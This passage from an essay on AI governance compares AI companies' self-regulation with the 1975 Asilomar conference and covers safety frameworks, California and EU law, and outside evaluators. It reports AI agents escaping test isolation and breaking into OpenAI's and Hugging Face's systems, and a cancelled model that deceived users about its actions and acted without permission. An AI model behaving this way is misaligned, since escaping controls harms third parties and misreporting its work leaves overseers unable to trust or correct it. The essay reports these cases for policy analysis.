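A senator has also complained about secrecy in the Senate's own work on AI. In September 2023, senators met technology executives behind closed doors for three hours to discuss AI regulation. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said he was disappointed that the meeting wasn't happening "in public" or in "a real hearing", Fortune (2023) reported. He did not refer to Kennedy in that remark, and Kennedy had been criticising scientists, not the Senate, for leaving the public out.

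### Historians and the fiftieth anniversary

The fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, in February 2025, brought more criticism. Hurlbut (2025) opens *Taking responsibility* without mentioning Kennedy or AI. He argues that scientists who govern themselves may win public acquiescence for a time, but that self-regulation has "engendered reactive distrust". Unlike Kennedy's argument, which would hold even if everyone trusted the scientists, Hurlbut's depends on evidence that self-regulation caused the distrust. Distrust of self-regulation is hard to separate from distrust of the companies that later sold the products.

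Shobita Parthasarathy, a University of Michigan policy scholar, spoke that month in a session called "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?" The Ford School of Public Policy's summary of her talk, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025), does not mention Kennedy. She argued that Asilomar taught scientists to rely mainly on technical knowledge to settle controversies. Its participants discussed whether modified organisms were dangerous and neglected questions such as whether a few companies would dominate farming. For AI, this would mean that including the public in discussions of safety is not enough if experts have already decided that safety is the only subject.

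Aidinoff and Kaiser question the history that both admirers and critics of Asilomar rely on. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), they describe the biologists' self-policing as "a small part of a much larger process" that included the Cambridge hearings and similar local debates in Ann Arbor, Princeton, San Diego and elsewhere. They do not name Kennedy, but their conclusion that "self-policing is not enough" supports his objection.

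Aidinoff and Kaiser's best evidence comes from physics. In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals began to hold papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that fission weapons were possible, and pressed their government harder to act. Scientists who withhold their work can't control how others respond. Aidinoff and Kaiser want oversight of AI to extend beyond researchers, with regular reviews as the technology and its uses change.

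Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that Luis Campos, the historian who led the organising of the "Spirit of Asilomar" anniversary conference, hoped it would address some of these criticisms. About 300 people from 25 countries attended, including social scientists, artists, regulators and about 60 early-career participants. The five themes included AI in biotechnology and biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had excluded. Campos told the audience that people remember the 1975 meeting in three ways: as responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of research, or as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation.

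Participants at the 2025 Asilomar meeting produced 27 "entreaties", or requests for action, instead of one agreed statement. Each needed support from only about a tenth of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) praises this openness to disagreement but points out a drawback. The 1975 scientists made a promise that a government agency could turn into a rule, whereas people who sign an entreaty ask someone else to act and promise nothing themselves. The 2025 meeting included a wider range of voices but produced less commitment, and the public was still mainly an audience.

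Other critics rejected the meeting outright. When it opened, 49 organisations and 41 individuals had signed a statement calling it "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain". GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted governments to regulate biotechnology, and that several critical scientists had applied unsuccessfully to attend. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified food and signed the statement itself. Its report is mainly about biotechnology, mentions AI only in combination with genetic engineering, and does not cite Kennedy.

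At least one critic attended. Kosmehl (2025), in *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”*, writes that only two of four planned working groups on AI took place, and that a few people in the AI discussions opposed any regulation.

In June 2026 the MIT Museum held a symposium on the 1976 Cambridge debate and put on a play that restaged it. Campos was again an organiser, along with the historian Robin Scheffler and the museum's director, Michael John Gorman. In an opinion article the following month, Gorman proposed Cambridge's citizen board as a model for AI. He argued that the city had found a path between recklessness and prohibition that "runs through the public rather than around it" (quoted by MIT News). In the excerpt in MIT STS's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), he bases his case on Cambridge rather than on Kennedy.

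The Cambridge case is a more useful precedent than Kennedy's remark because it shows citizens making a decision. But Gorman himself describes recombinant DNA as "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. He concludes that the stakes are higher. The difference also makes the model harder to copy, because Harvard needed a laboratory in Cambridge and the city council could refuse it.

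### Asilomar as a success to copy

Other writers think AI researchers should imitate the biologists. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* calls the biotechnology industry that followed the conference a model to which AI "could well aspire". The biologists had agreed on graded precautions, whereas the 2017 AI meeting produced only principles. Quartz wanted AI companies to agree on which research is dangerous and how to limit it.

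Quartz's criticism that the AI principles said too little is reasonable, though it conflicts with Stilgoe's objection that the wrong people had written them. More detailed rules could reduce the danger, but they would also be more like the public policy that Kennedy said scientists should not make alone.

Michael Rogers, who covered the 1975 conference for Rolling Stone, also thinks its rules "worked well enough". Rogers (2023) considers AI a harder problem because much of the research happens in private companies, which are more difficult to regulate than universities. He expected politicians, rather than researchers, to write the rules for AI, which Kennedy would have preferred.

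Paul Berg had doubts about how widely his own model could apply. In a 2008 Nature article, he advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to work with the wider public on regulation as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he wrote, "it will simply be too late". Berg was writing about biology, but Quartz made the comparison with AI, noting that most AI scientists work for private companies. Blue and Hogan use the same article to criticize the 2017 meeting. If Berg was right, the time for an AI version of Asilomar had probably passed before the pause letter appeared.

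## Does the objection fit what AI companies do now?

Corporate scientists do most of the leading work in AI, and their employers write most of the rules for it. The companies first set out these rules in promises to the White House. They now do so mainly in safety frameworks, which state what safeguards particular capabilities or risks would require. Some law now backs these frameworks, so Kennedy's objection applies only to the extent that the companies still decide what the rules require.

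### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to secure the files that contain a trained model, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September.

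The administration negotiated the text of the commitments with the companies, and each company then decided how much testing was enough. The commitments gave no agency the power to inspect or fine anyone, although a company that falsely claimed to have kept them might have faced a consumer-protection case. Elected officials had at least asked for these commitments, which they had not done for the Asilomar terms. But Congress never voted on them, and the public saw them only after the companies had agreed.

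The companies were supposed to keep the promises until regulation covered much the same issues. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, removing the main binding federal measure that had followed the promises.

By then the companies had made further promises at international summits. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI developers, including several that had never joined the White House commitments, agreed to publish safety frameworks. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI reports on its own progress on the promises it made in Seoul and at the earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England.

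### Who controls the safety frameworks?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind relies on internal review councils. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model was safe to release. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to elect directors. The Trust comes closest to an outside check, but the public doesn't choose its members and can't remove them.

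The rules can be quite specific. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that its Astra model was the first to reach this threshold. A model at the lower "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

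This is much closer to the graded containment of 1975 than the vague AI principles of 2017 were. It also has the same weakness as the biologists' scheme, because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides how much remaining risk is acceptable for everyone else.

OpenAI can also change the rules. When it revised the framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause and complained that the revision made it optional to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

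Anthropic made a related change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would hold back more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind has also warned that it may not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopt similar ones. The companies' argument is reasonable, since one firm's restraint protects nobody if another releases an equally dangerous model. But a city doesn't relax its building code because one builder ignored it. If safety depends on every developer following the rule, their argument supports a law that covers them all.

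### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer of 2026, before OpenAI cancelled a model that September, its AI agents got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of hacking ability. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks.

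On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking capabilities. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it announced a wider slowdown. TechSpot noted that this came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. The timing doesn't prove that Sanders caused the slowdown, but OpenAI was under political pressure when it acted.

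OpenAI was soon releasing models again. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) described a "breakneck" September in which the company released GPT-6 Astra and then two related models. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped it.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's summary of its reasons.

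OpenAI set that standard itself. For GPT-6 Astra, it had described a "blocking alignment evaluation", a test of whether a model behaves as people intend, which the model had to pass before staff could use it. The published capability thresholds cover what a model is able to do, but Jain's two complaints were about how GPT-6.1 behaved, so an outsider could not have predicted the cancellation from those thresholds.

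In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after judging it fit by its own standard, as it had when it judged the previous model unfit. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company uses at each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse once customers have it.

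Outsiders could read these documents and Jain's explanation, but the public could not try the cancelled model. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, a procedure for disputes and rules about when the assessors may publish.

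METR had just been through a similar exercise at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material might help competitors. METR saw the evidence and was allowed to disclose that there had been redactions, but readers still have to take much of the case on trust.

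OpenAI deserves the same credit for cancelling a model as the biologists do for stopping their experiments in 1974. The cancellation exposed nobody to a new danger, and the company gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell. The problem is with decisions to go ahead. The biologists agreed to restart their work at a meeting attended by sixteen reporters, and several who voted no said so. OpenAI's leadership could make the equivalent decision without a vote and with no reporters present. That decision would also apply only to OpenAI, whereas the biologists' terms became the interim rule for every federally funded laboratory in the country.

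### Proposals for shared limits

That last difference would shrink if the companies agreed on common rules, and in late 2026 they began to discuss such rules. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

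OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

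Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and said he was eager to work on shared ones. He agreed that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. But the perplexity score comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable.

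This is an argument about measurement, and experts should have it. But society must decide how much more capable than people AI should be allowed to become, and OpenAI agrees. In 2023 it had already written that people around the world should "democratically decide" the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a process for this. The November proposal left that problem unsolved.

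Both companies want governments involved. OpenAI has asked them to test models before release and help coordinate a slower pace of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But neither company is waiting for a law. OpenAI has said it will build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support".

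An agreement among the leading developers would resemble Asilomar more than any single company's framework does. Competitors would jointly decide how much danger everyone else should accept, and Kennedy's objection would be stronger the better the agreement worked. The agreement might still make people safer than having none.

### The laws now in force

AI companies already have legal duties, whereas no statute covered most recombinant DNA research when the biologists met. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain significant changes. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

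At least in California, the state can now punish a company for breaking the rules in its published framework. But the company still writes those rules, and the act does not set the level of risk at which a company must stop.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine them. A code of practice describes how developers can comply. According to CIO Dive's summary, it makes them responsible for reducing the risk of harm and requires technical documents that EU officials can review. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, campaigners and academics, so companies helped shape the rules but did not make the final decisions.

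The United States has no comparable federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order revived the dispute over local rules that had helped defeat Kennedy's bill. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in May 2026 OpenAI was still aligning its practices with SB 53.

A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers what California and the EU require. The company still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its *Preparedness Framework*, which goes beyond the law in places and may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore answers to regulators on the legal requirements but largely polices its own compliance with the *Preparedness Framework*.

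### Differences from 1975

These laws and the competition between AI companies both weaken the comparison with Asilomar. No agency funds OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the way the NIH funded the biologists, so no funder can impose one company's framework on the rest. Companies also ordinarily decide whether to sell their own products, and it seems a stretch to call every such decision about an AI model public policy.

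In other ways Kennedy's objection is stronger now. The biologists wanted to get back to their research, but few of them stood to make a fortune from it in 1975. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public last August when OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been sincere, but each had a large financial stake in the decision.

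The danger is also less hypothetical. Nobody could point to a person whom recombinant DNA had harmed, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. AI products are also already in use, and a technology that many people rely on is harder to control than one that a few laboratories have paused. In Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how courts mostly kept out the polygraph, or lie detector, but employers adopted it anyway. By 1983, employers and other users outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring.

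### The companies' replies

The companies' most obvious defence is that they understand their models better than anyone else. This is usually true, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders lack access more than skill. Anthropic has acknowledged the lack of access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can't see" what happens inside AI companies, and that Anthropic will give embedded evaluators information comparable to what its own risk assessors have. The companies' expertise also has limits. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it.

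Speed is a better argument for self-regulation. OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for AI that can hack on its own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A law with the same thresholds would be just as outdated, and Congress would have taken longer to replace it. But a legislature can let an agency update technical rules, as it does for medicines and aircraft. In 1975–76 the NIH took sixteen months to replace the biologists' interim terms. That would be slow for AI, but it is faster than most laws are passed.

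The companies can also present their voluntary rules as drafts for law. On 28 September 2026, the day the GPT-6.1 cancellation became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. A regulator could adopt a similar requirement. Legislators built on existing company practice in SB 53, as the NIH did with the Asilomar statement. Whoever writes the first draft has a lasting advantage, because everyone else then has to propose amendments to it.

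The remaining defence is that companies ask the public what it wants. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. They voted online on one another's suggestions, casting about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. Anthropic turned the suggestions with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility.

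Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules for a chatbot. But the result did not bind Anthropic, which kept its own constitution and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. The participants were also asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one or when to stop.

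In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The 64% might not vote for a pause, though. The Cambridge city council halted recombinant DNA research but let it resume after its citizens' board had studied the evidence. People who had to weigh a slower pace against new medicines or a rival country's progress might also change their minds, in either direction.

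The Cambridge board could also only recommend, but it was advising elected councillors who could make its conclusions law. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that everyone affected by AI should have a part in governing it. It describes a late-night council hearing in Texas where a woman asked whether there would be an opportunity to weigh in. When the mayor told her that she was doing so now, she asked, "With any power?"
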